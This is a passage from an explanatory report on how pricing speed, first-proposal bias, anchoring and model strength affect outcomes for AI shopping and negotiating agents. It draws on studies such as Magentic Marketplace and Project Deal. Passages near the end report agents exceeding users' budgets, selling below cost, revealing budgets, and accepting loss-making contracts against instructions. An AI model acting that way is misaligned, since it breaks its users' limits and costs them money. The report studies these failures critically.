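Both shops earn more when one reprices faster, because their customers pay more. When the faster shop reprices daily, the average bottle costs $22.80 instead of $20, though the example exaggerates the rise because nobody in it stops buying. Most of the gain comes from switching from weekly to daily repricing. Going from hourly to instant repricing adds only about $6 a week to the faster shop's profit against a rival that reprices on Sundays.

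The slower shop has no reason to match the faster one's speed either. If it also repriced daily, both would charge $20 again and the slower shop would lose $120 a week. It would gain only by becoming the faster shop. Brown and MacKay found more generally that when firms choose how often to reprice, they end up with unequal speeds.

To see whether real sellers behave like this, they collected 3.6 million hourly prices for allergy medicines from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They did not reveal which retailer was which.

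| Retailer | How often it could reprice | Price of the same product compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Within an hour | – |
| B | Within an hour | 6.6% higher |
| C | Daily | 9.6% higher |
| D | Weekly | 28% higher |
| E | Weekly | 33% higher |

The fast retailers responded to the slow ones. In the 72 hours after D changed a product's price, A made 0.77 more price changes to the same product than it otherwise would have, an increase of 13%. B made 0.32 more, an increase of 34%. These responses took up to two or three days, which was still fast enough because D could not change its prices again until Sunday.

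Other differences between the retailers might explain the price gaps. Brown and MacKay compared packs of different sizes to estimate shipping and distribution costs, and concluded that these were not the main cause. They could not rule out differences in demand. For example, a slow retailer's customers might care less about price. In a simulation fitted to the five retailers' prices and market shares, unequal technology raised average prices by 5% compared with simultaneous pricing. Profits rose by 10%, and consumer surplus, the buyers' total gain from their purchases, fell by 4%. The evidence for a link between speed and price is stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect, which depends on the simulated shoppers behaving like real ones.

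Prices can also rise when every seller uses software that responds to rivals' prices. Brown and MacKay showed that simple rules of this kind can sustain prices as high as a cartel's, without any agreement or punishment scheme. Such rules can also drive prices out of control. In one case Brown and MacKay cite, an Amazon seller priced a book at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each full round raised the price by about 27%, until it reached nearly $24 million.

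A seller can both commit first and react fastest. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), one firm commits to a pricing rule for many periods and uses its speed to carry the rule out. The rule makes high prices the rival's most profitable choice, even if the rival thinks only about the present. The fast firm can earn more than it would in a cartel, and consumers can be worse off than under one. This result is theoretical. MacKay told WTOP that the research had not looked at which companies do this, though he named online retailers and petrol stations as possible examples (*What’s ‘algorithmic coercion,’ and why is it making things we buy more*, 2026).

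### Which move is worth buying?

An agent can use its speed to move either first or last, and which is better depends on how its move changes the other side's best response. When A and B divide $100, the more A demands, the less B can ask for, so A wants to commit first. When two shops compete on price, a higher price at one makes a higher price the best response at the other (economists call such prices strategic complements). Both shops then gain if one sets its price after the other rather than at the same time, and the one that moves last gains more.

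An agent can profit from committing first only if the other side can verify the commitment before making its own, and if the agent has a good estimate of what the other side will accept. If the seller binds herself to $250 while the shop across town is selling the same bicycle for $240, the student buys from the shop. If she had spent longer learning about his alternatives, she could have committed to $239 and made the sale. Committing first is therefore most valuable to an agent that already knows the other side's alternatives, and an agent that doesn't may do better to use its speed to learn them.

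A seller can profit from moving last only if it sees its rival's price and responds while the rival is unable to change it. If the rival can respond just as quickly, the advantage disappears. The buyer also has to be willing to wait, because a shop can't undercut a $240 quote that the buyer's agent has already accepted.

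## Do AI buyers take the first offer they receive?

AI buyers may often accept an offer before a slower seller can beat it. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which agents buy from other agents. The buyers paid for the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10- to 30-fold. Their experiment is the most direct evidence so far that AI buyers reward speed, but it tested less than the 10- to 30-fold figure suggests.

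### A market run by agents

Each customer and each business in the market has its own agent. A customer's agent searches a catalogue, asks businesses about prices and amenities, and pays for one of the order proposals they send back. Bansal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, generated artificial data for Mexican restaurants and contractors, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. One customer, for example, wants crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

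An order satisfies a customer only if it includes every item and amenity requested. The customer's gain from it is

utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Bansal and colleagues set the value at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, the right order is worth $22 to this customer, and paying $10 for it yields a utility of $12. Paying $10 at a restaurant without live music yields −$10. The formula contains no charge for time. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases.

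The buyers ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. When the search tool returned the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the highest possible welfare. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, but still better than if they had simply bought from the cheapest business with the right menu, regardless of amenities.

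Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the limit rose from 3 results to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 (which Bansal and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning) and by 65.4% for Sonnet 4. Most models wrote to only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to more than a hundred, and its welfare still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350, according to Microsoft's project web page, *Magentic Marketplace*. Bansal and colleagues suspect that an agent with a long list contacts more unsuitable businesses, so the early proposals it receives are more likely to be poor, and it then accepts one of them.

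### First on the list and first to reply

Bansal and colleagues tested separately whether agents favour the business at the top of the search results and whether they favour the one that replies first. For the first test, they changed only the order of three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The small Qwen3-4B chose the last position 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

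The order of replies mattered far more. Microsoft lists how often each model paid for the first, second and third proposals to arrive:

| Buyer's model | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

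The larger Qwen3-14B scored zero in every column, probably because it seldom completed a payment. The mildest case was GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, where it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage for the first.

These percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each model probably made about 15 purchases. In that case, Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal 14 times and the third once. An agent choosing at random would favour the first proposal that heavily in about two of every million sets of 15 purchases, so the preference is real, but its size is much less certain. A model that takes the third proposal 18% of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of never taking it in 15 purchases. Fifteen purchases also can't produce a ratio of 30 to 1, because the most lopsided result short of 15 to 0 is 14 to 1. The upper end of the 10–30 range is therefore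 probably not a measurement of any one model.

### Does speed beat quality?

In a talk also called *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal summed up the result as "Speed beats quality" and said that a business gains more from responding fast than from offering a better deal. An experiment could show this only if later proposals were better than earlier ones. Bansal and colleagues say the businesses in the listing test were identical but do not describe those in the proposal test. If those were identical too, buyers missed no better deal by taking the first offer, just as a student who hears from three sellers of the same bicycle, all priced at $230, loses nothing by buying from the first to write.

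They did not report varying latency either. They recorded the order in which proposals arrived, so a business that replied a second before its rivals and one that replied an hour before them would both count as first. A business could also reply first without computing faster, because it happened to check for messages sooner or because the customer's agent had written to it first. According to Microsoft's *Agents*, part of the documentation for the marketplace software, a business's agent that finds no messages sleeps for a set interval before it checks again. To measure the reward for speed, an experimenter could delay one seller's replies by a few seconds, then by a few minutes, and change nothing else.

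The buyers could apparently have waited. Microsoft's *Marketplace Protocol* describes agents that fetch their messages periodically, and it mentions no expiry date for proposals. The customer's model also chooses its next action at every step, so it could have checked for messages again before paying. Since the utility formula doesn't penalize delay, an agent that did not know what the other businesses would offer had good reason to wait. By that standard, buying at once was a mistake, even if it didn't reduce the customer's utility in the end.

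But some agents may have known what other businesses would offer, because they could ask about prices in ordinary messages before any formal proposal arrived. Sonnet 4.5 probably did compare prices at some point. Microsoft reports that when the model started with the three best matches, it achieved higher welfare than a rule of choosing at random among the businesses that met every requirement. Taking the first suitable proposal would only have equalled that rule, unless the cheaper businesses also tended to reply sooner. An agent that chooses a business in conversation, and then asks only that business for a proposal, will always accept the first proposal it receives, so counting accepted proposals by order of arrival would exaggerate its bias.

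The best evidence that haste hurts customers is that welfare fell with longer lists, but this evidence is weak. In Microsoft's figures, GPT-4o took the first proposal every time, yet its customers' welfare fell the least as its list grew, so something else must explain most of the larger losses. Microsoft observed that Sonnet 4, which had the largest loss, often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted.

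A better test would measure how much of a discount being first is worth. The experimenter could make the second proposal 1% cheaper than the first, then 5%, then 20%, to find how large the discount must be before the agent turns down the first proposal for the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) already measures marketing cues this way, by estimating how much extra an AI shopper will pay for a product that carries one. If a 1% discount is enough, speed matters only when offers are nearly equal. If the agent needs 20%, Bansal's summary is right, and a seller could profit by spending money on faster replies instead of lower prices.

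### How long should a buyer wait?

Accepting the first offer is sometimes correct, because every further quote costs something. Economists who study search have a rule for when to stop, and *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) gives a version for shoppers who can return to any earlier quote. These shoppers should stop once the expected saving from one more quote is no greater than its cost.

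Suppose sellers' prices for an item are spread evenly between $80 and $120, and each further quote costs the buyer 20 cents in computing and time. The best price so far is p. The next quote will be lower with a probability of (p − 80)/40, and if it is lower, it will save (p − 80)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected saving, which the buyer sets equal to the cost:

(p − 80)²/80 = 0.20, which gives p = $84

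So the agent should accept a price of $84 or less and otherwise keep asking. The average first quote is $100, and only one quote in ten is $84 or less. On average, an agent that follows the rule collects ten quotes, spends $2 on them and pays $82 for the item, for a total of $84. An agent that always takes the first offer pays an average of $100 plus 20 cents for the quote, which is $16.20 more.

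The threshold rises with the cost of a quote:

| Cost of each quote | Highest price to accept | Average number of quotes | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $84.00 | 10 | $82.00 |
| $0.60 | $86.93 | 5.8 | $83.46 |
| $5.00 | $100.00 | 2 | $90.00 |
| $20.00 | $120.00 | 1 | $100.00 |

The slow reasoning agent described earlier spends roughly sixty cents on tokens for one reply, and even that agent should turn down most first offers. Always taking the first offer makes sense only if each quote costs $20 or more, which is half the range of prices. Few shoppers are in that position, though a traveller whose last train leaves in two minutes might be.

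The order of the offers doesn't affect this calculation. *BEACON* (2025), which uses the same theory to decide how many answers to sample from a language model, credits the rule to Weitzman (1979) and notes that the threshold depends only on the spread of offers and the cost of getting another one.

The rule assumes that the agent can always find another seller and that old offers stay open. With only three sellers, an agent that waits for all of them pays $90 on average, plus the cost of two extra quotes. If each offer lapses as soon as the agent asks for the next, the agent should accept higher prices. The third seller's price will average $100 and costs 20 cents to obtain, so a second offer of up to $100.20 is worth taking. By the same calculation, the agent should accept a first offer of up to $95.30, which it will get 38% of the time. That is still well below the 60% to 100% in Microsoft's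 market, where offers apparently did not lapse.

Whether an agent should take the first offer also depends on what it believes about prices. In *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations*, the shopper does not know whether prices are generally low or high. The more confident it is that they are low, the longer it should hold out for a bargain. A shopper who is sure that every seller charges the same should buy at once. So an agent in Microsoft's market that had already learned that the three businesses were identical would have been right to accept the first proposal.

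Speed would still help some sellers if the agent followed the rule. If two sellers charge $82 and $83, the agent buys from whichever replies first, which may be the one charging $83. But a seller charging $100 would gain nothing by replying faster. To stop rewarding speed entirely, the agent would have to collect all the offers before choosing.

### Have newer models stopped doing it?

The models in Microsoft's experiment all date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the proposal test on newer models. The closest test is *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), which gave 28 models 3,600 choices among New York hotels and presented each choice twice, with the options in a different order. Five models, all with at most 8 billion parameters, picked the first-listed option 88% to 100% of the time, whatever the hotels were like. The other 23 responded at least partly to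 the hotels themselves. GPT-5.4 was the most sensitive to price and booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while the model with the most expensive bookings averaged $393 on the same tasks.

Kireyev set a generous threshold, counting a model as reading the options if it chose the first-listed one no more than 85% of the time. The most biased model to pass chose the first option 80.7% of the time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* also found that its AI shoppers strongly favoured whichever option came first (primacy bias), so listing order still has an effect.

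More importantly, *PriceBench* shows the model every option at once, so it tests whether the model compares the offers it has, not whether it would wait for a later one. In Microsoft's market, Sonnet 4.5 did not favor businesses at the top of a list, yet it took the first proposal 14 times out of 15. A newer model could likewise pass Kireyev's test and still buy too soon.

GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake in a double auction, where anyone can post a price or accept one already posted. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) put 11 buyers and 11 sellers into such a market, and each agent knew only its own reservation price. Six trades per round would have captured all the available surplus. Agents running on GPT-5.4 kept improving their offers one cent at a time and mostly refused to accept the other side's price until the gap had almost closed. Each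 round ended after 300 turns, by which time they had completed only 2.2 to 3.8 trades on average and captured 36% to 67% of the surplus. Markets of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed 5.5 to 6.2 trades and captured 79% to 91%.

A buyer that sees a complete proposal and a button to pay may behave quite differently from one that sees a list of changing prices. The instructions also differed. Struski and colleagues told their agents to maximise profit but not how to weigh profit against the risk of making no trade. Haste is not necessarily a fixed trait of language models, and a stronger model will not necessarily wait for the right length of time.

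Training can make an agent less hasty. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) compares transcripts of a seller's agent before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and is rewarded for good results. Three buyers opened with nearly identical bids of $9.00 to $10.50, which hid how much each could afford. The untrained agent went straight to the buyer who had bid $10.50, whose budget was $25.40, and never approached another who could have paid $40.11. The trained agent first quoted its list price of $34.99 to all three. Two barely raised their bids, but the third went from $10.45 to $18, and the agent held out until that buyer reached $32.50. The trained agent obtained 84.7% of the surplus, compared with 1.5% for the untrained agent.

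These are single negotiations chosen as illustrations, and the untrained agent went wrong by following the highest opening bid, not the earliest. Still, the trained agent spent its first three turns finding out what each party would do before committing to one, and that approach would also suit a hasty buyer.

### The first price in a negotiation

People could easily confuse first-proposal bias with anchoring, since both benefit whoever goes first. First-proposal bias affects which seller gets the deal, while anchoring pulls the final price within a deal towards the first price named.

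The clearest test of anchoring changes the opening price and nothing else. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, did this in AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets. A seller offered the same camera at $550 or at $520, and in a further version the buyer named a price first. The average final prices were:

| Buyer's model | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
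|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Starting $30 higher raised the final price by $5 to $15. Opening the bidding helped two of the buyers but not Gemini 1.5 Flash, which paid more when it opened than in either of the other versions. These models are long out of date, so the exact amounts matter less than the pattern. Naming a price first is of little use to an agent that can't keep to it. Oh and colleagues describe one such buyer, on GPT-4o mini, that offered $480, cut its offer to $475 and then $450, and finally went back up to $480 and agreed.

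First offers influence newer models in a similar way. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, colour and warranty. Each agent had private weights for how much each term mattered to it. The final agreements followed the first proposed price much more closely than they followed these weights. When only the seller's agent received a ranked summary of what the buyer wanted, the seller did worse and the buyer did better, because the seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. Cosentino and colleagues ran the main experiments with Qwen3-235B and repeated them with DeepSeek-R1, both open models.

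An opening offer can predict the final deal without causing it. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, the final terms followed the opening offer more closely when the buyer made it than when the seller did. But only the buyer knew its type, and different types opened with different offers. A buyer's opening offer may therefore predict the result because it reveals what the buyer wants rather than because it anchors the seller. AgoraBench avoids this problem because its seller asked for either $550 or $520 for the same camera.

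Struski and colleagues found the most extreme case of anchoring in their double auction. After one side posted the experiment's opening offer, nearly all GPT-5.4 agents on the other side named their reservation price as their first price, which would leave them no profit if someone accepted it. They could have asked for more and backed down later. With GPT-5.4 mini, the pattern partly reversed, and in some runs the side that opened gave away its profit while the other side tried to make one. Each model took part in only ten runs, so the difference may not be reliable.

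Speed played no part in that result, because the software chose at random which agent acted next. An agent also doesn't normally need to be fast to set an anchor. If the student's agent starts the conversation with an offer of $205, it has named the first price even if it took four minutes to write the message. Speed does affect anchoring when several sellers answer the same request, because the quickest seller names the first price that the buyer's agent sees. If the buyer's agent waits for the other offers, it will not automatically buy from that seller, but it may still treat the first price as a reasonable starting point when it haggles with the others.

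## How much does a stronger or newer model gain for its user?

If a buyer's agent waits for all the offers, sellers gain little by replying first, and the price depends more on how well the agents bargain. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured how much a stronger model gains for its user in a market where people traded their own belongings.

### Opus against Haiku

In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. Their agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and the employees could not intervene.

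Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that the employees exchanged the goods afterwards. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

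The software called on agents in random order, so Haiku gained nothing by replying faster. The gap between the models must come from what they wrote and decided on their turns. Both models are from the same generation, so the gap reflects strength rather than newness.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | Probability of so large a gap if the models were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per user | +2.07 | 0.1% |
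| Price when selling the same item | +$2.68 | 3.0% |
| Price when buying the same item | −$2.45 | 1.5% |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 37.8% |

The last two differences are not significant at the 5% level. The price differences are significant, and they are large for goods with a median price of $12. The average person in the real market made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so the two price effects would add up to about $14 per person. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

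Anthropic warns that its estimates of the price effects may be too high, because the completed deals are not a random sample and Opus may have found better opportunities. Raw averages overstate the effects even more. Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, while Opus buyers paid them $18.63. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimated for the same item, probably because the two groups were buying different things.

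Much of what Opus gained for its users came from the other side of the deal. If buyer and seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the estimates imply that the price rises by only 23 cents, so neither gains much. Giving everyone Opus did not clearly produce more trade either. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, slightly below the average of 196 across all four markets. For cheap goods, the gain may not cover the cost of running the model. At 60 cents a reply, the slow reasoning agent described earlier would use up a $2.50 gain in about four messages.

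The users' instructions made less difference than the model. Sellers who asked for aggressive haggling got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices, and buyers who asked for it paid no less. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees' agents traded books, reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did.

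Other experiments suggest that instructions matter more. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites a market in which people wrote their own agents' prompts, and the outcomes varied more than when people bargained with each other. The discount factors in Liang and Xu's prompts also had a large effect. Numbers in a prompt, such as an asking price or a discount factor, may affect outcomes more than a request to be tough.

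### What a weaker agent costs

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's agent opened, and the two took turns for up to 30 rounds, so speed again had no effect. To measure how much money a weaker model costs its user, they matched DeepSeek-R1, one of the best bargainers, with three weaker models and compared the 39 negotiations in which every pairing reached a deal.

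| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from retail | Average payment compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
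| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

The weak sellers did much worse than the weak buyers, and the last column understates their losses because it measures the sale price, not the profit. If a shop pays $80 for an item it could sell for $100, a 14% lower price cuts its profit by 70%. The column also gives most weight to houses, since the average payment was about $1.4 million, so the discounts are a better guide for ordinary goods.

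OpenAI's GPT-4.1 earned the most profit overall, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5. o3 was best at keeping its prices up, but it closed fewer deals than most models and earned less than GPT-4.1.

Weak agents also broke their users' limits. Zhu and colleagues set some budgets below the seller's cost, so the agents should have walked away. Qwen2.5-7B went over its user's budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. DeepSeek-R1's rates were 1.7% and 0.5%. Model strength only partly explains these differences, because GPT-4o mini, a small model, overspent in 0.4% of cases and o3 in 2.7%. GPT-4o mini closed few deals, which probably kept its rate down.

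A generous budget could also cost the buyer money. Buyers' agents with the largest budgets obtained discounts almost nine percentage points smaller than those with the smallest. Some agents told the seller their budget when asked, and then paid more than the retail price. The student who would pay $260 for a bicycle might do better to give such an agent a limit of $230, though he might then miss a deal he would have wanted.

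Zhu and colleagues also found that larger versions of Qwen2.5 bargained better than smaller ones. Oh and colleagues saw the same pattern among Gemini models but no consistent link between size and negotiating score across all the models they tested. Their score includes more than profit, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Creating value and capturing it

In a bicycle sale, the two sides negotiate only the price, so one side's gain is the other's loss. A supply contract also sets a quantity, and the wrong quantity reduces the total profit the two sides can share. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, each unit cost $30 to make and sold to the public for $60, and only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. Ordering the average demand maximizes expected joint profit, at about $2,161 for 80 units or $961 for 40. Ordering 60 units would lower either figure by about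 $366, however the parties split the profit.

Stronger models came closer to the best contract. The companies' top models captured an average of 98.9% of the possible joint profit, their middle models 96.4% and their weakest 91.0%. The top models also took more rounds (3.25, compared with 2.75 for the weakest). In 19.2% of the weakest models' negotiations, at least one side agreed, against its instructions, to a contract on which it expected to lose money. The rate was 0.6% for the middle models and zero for the top ones. Most of these mistakes came from GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that don't reason before they answer. In 79% of the mistakes, a buyer promised to pay more than it could expect to earn.

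Model strength accounted for 66% of the variation in joint profit that the design could explain, but only 8% of the variation in how the parties divided it. Liang and Xu conclude that more capable models create more value, while patience determines how the parties divide it. But the 8% is a poor guide to what a user gains from a stronger model, because each model in that part of the experiment bargained with a copy of itself, so the results could not show any advantage over a weaker opponent.

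Liang and Xu tested that advantage separately by pairing GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5 mini. The table gives the buyer's share of the profit.

| | Buyer uses GPT-5 mini | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses GPT-5 mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Seller uses GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 37.9% |

Upgrading gained a buyer 3 to 10 percentage points and a seller 7 to 14. The seller's model mattered more, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' shops. GPT-5.2 got some of its advantage by holding out. When it sold to GPT-5 mini, negotiations lasted 0.43 rounds longer than when the roles were reversed. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) shows a similar pattern for two Google models of the same generation. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 44.9% of the surplus when it reached a deal, while the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash won 24.3%. Pro gave up about half of the remaining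 surplus in each round, and Flash gave up two-thirds.

A model's general strength predicts much less about how well it bargains when the models come from different companies. When Liang and Xu set the three top models against each other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 66.7% of the profit as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller, although it had created nearly as much joint profit as the others when it bargained with itself. A user who picks a model by its general ability could end up with a poor bargainer. More reasoning may not help either, because raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort shortened the talks without significantly changing how the profit was split.

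### Is a newer model a better bargainer?

Few experiments can separate the benefit of a newer model from that of a stronger one, because the newer models tested are usually also stronger. In Liang and Xu's study, the weakest model from each company is also from an older generation. Their closest like-for-like comparison is between Gemini 2.5 Flash and its successor, Gemini 3 Flash. The newer model captured 99.1% of the possible profit, compared with 98.7% for the older one, but took 3.11 rounds instead of 2.45. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini looks far more worthwhile, since the older model made loss-making deals in 36.2% of its negotiations and the newer one belongs to a group with a rate of 0.6%. But GPT-5 mini also reasons before it answers, so the improvement may have little to do with its age. All four models bargained with copies of themselves, so these results don't show how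 a user would fare by upgrading before the other side did.

*The Language of Bargaining* (2026) compares two generations of OpenAI models as sellers in English. GPT-4o had an advantage of 19.1 to 20.0 points over the buyer, while GPT-3.5 had an advantage of 0.2 to 0.9. But GPT-3.5 reached 26.5 to 28.1 as a buyer, so the older model was not weak in both roles. Both models are now several generations out of date.

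*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison fairer by giving every model the same opponent, a programmed negotiator. The software sets the negotiator's reservation price, urgency and temperament and hides them from the agents. Thirteen agents each played the same 1,800 negotiations. The leading models nearly always closed a deal when one was possible but differed in how much of the surplus they won, so a high rate of agreement is no longer much of a reason to choose one model over another.

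No published experiment appears to match one generation's best model against the next generation's in a single market. Yale University has announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, which could help, but the announcement did not identify the models or the winner (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks*, 2026). For now, the evidence that replacing an old model prevents expensive mistakes is stronger than the evidence that it wins a better price.

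### Would users notice?

People who got worse prices in Project Deal did not seem to feel cheated. Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. An average near 4 does not prove that every deal looked fair, because ratings of deals that favoured one party could cancel out ratings of deals that favoured the other.

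The participants also ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which models had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if people had no real preference. But the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference, because at least 20 of the 28 would have had to choose Opus for the result to be statistically significant.

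Users may also have cared more about which items they got than about a couple of dollars. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. In Project Swap, after a five-minute chat, agents ranked pairs of books the same way their users did 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic attributed the market's shortcomings mostly to what the agents didn't know about people, and less to how the agents traded. A user could be happier with an agent that knew their taste, even if it bargained less well.

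A worse price would be harder to spot outside an experiment. Project Deal's participants saw four sets of results side by side, but a shopper sees only one price and can't tell what a different agent would have paid. A shopper who is unaware of the loss has no reason to switch agents or complain.

### Unequal agents

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that such losses could widen the gap between rich and poor. They distinguish three ways people's access to agents can differ: whether they can use one at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. They count speed as part of quality, but expect intelligence and access to tools to matter more for inequality.

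In their view, agents differ from earlier technologies because they compete directly, so a seller's better agent can raise the price a buyer pays. Companies already charge more for stronger reasoning and faster responses, and people with few other resources are likely to depend most on whatever agent they have. If a household bought $30,000 of goods a year through agents and paid 2% too much, as Zhu and colleagues' weakest buyers did, it would lose $600 a year in amounts too small to notice. Sharp and colleagues point out that the law offers little help, because many small disadvantages do not add up to one clearly defined wrong.

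Sharp and colleagues also give reasons for optimism. Running a model keeps getting cheaper, and if the benefits of better models taper off, a basic agent may be good enough for most purposes. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform a stronger one if they differ enough from each other. Societies also tolerate very unequal access to lawyers and financial advisers, and Sharp and colleagues leave open whether unequal access to agents should be judged more strictly. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that agents could reduce the power imbalance between online platforms and their users.

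Many shoppers would otherwise pay the sticker price, so even a weak agent can save them money. GPT-3.5 got 3% off when it faced DeepSeek-R1, so its user would save $15 on a $500 television. A user with DeepSeek-R1 would save about $31. Shahidi and colleagues note that users also weigh the quality of a decision against the effort saved, so an agent that bargained only as well as its user could still be worth having.

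There is less direct evidence that agents beat unaided people. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three and could make their own moves or use an AI model. The gains from letting the model play for them were only suggestive. The model was also better than people at the game, so the experiment doesn't show that a cheap agent would outperform them.

The case for cheap agents depends on list prices staying the same. Suppose shops come to expect haggling and raise their list prices by 5%. A buyer whose agent gets 3% off then pays nearly 2% more than the old list price, while one whose agent gets 6.1% off pays 1.4% less. A buyer without an agent pays 5% more.

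*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions two proposed remedies, a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but says an easy solution is unlikely. Credentials could work for two neighbours trading a bicycle, but they would do little for a shopper who wants something from a particular shop and can't choose the shop's agent.

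The worst errors are easier to prevent. Liang and Xu recommend that firms using weak models have separate software check the profit on every contract before anyone signs it. A shopping app could refuse any payment above the user's budget, whichever model negotiated. That would stop an agent from spending $270 on a $260 budget, but it would not help the agent negotiate the price down to $230.

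## When does computing time cost an agent the deal?

Stronger models often take longer to reply. This didn't put them at a disadvantage in Project Deal, where the software called on agents in random order, but in a real marketplace a slow agent may miss a deal. Researchers were building bargaining programs with deadlines long before language models could negotiate, and those programs show how slow computing can lose a deal.

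### Conceding by the clock

The simplest bargaining programs give way as time runs out. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, supplied the standard formula. For a buyer's agent, the offer at time t is

offer = opening price + (limit − opening price) × (t/T)^(1/β)

where T is the deadline and β (beta) controls how early the agent concedes. Suppose the student's agent opens at $160, can go up to $260 and has ten minutes to buy the bicycle.

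| Time elapsed | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | $160 | $160 | $160 |
| 2.5 minutes | $160 | $185 | $236 |
| 5 minutes | $163 | $210 | $247 |
| 7.5 minutes | $184 | $235 | $254 |
| 9 minutes | $219 | $250 | $258 |
| 10 minutes | $260 | $260 | $260 |

de Jonge (2022), in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*, calls agents like the first one hard-headed. They make more profit when they reach a deal but are more likely to end up without one. Agents like the last one reach more deals on worse terms.

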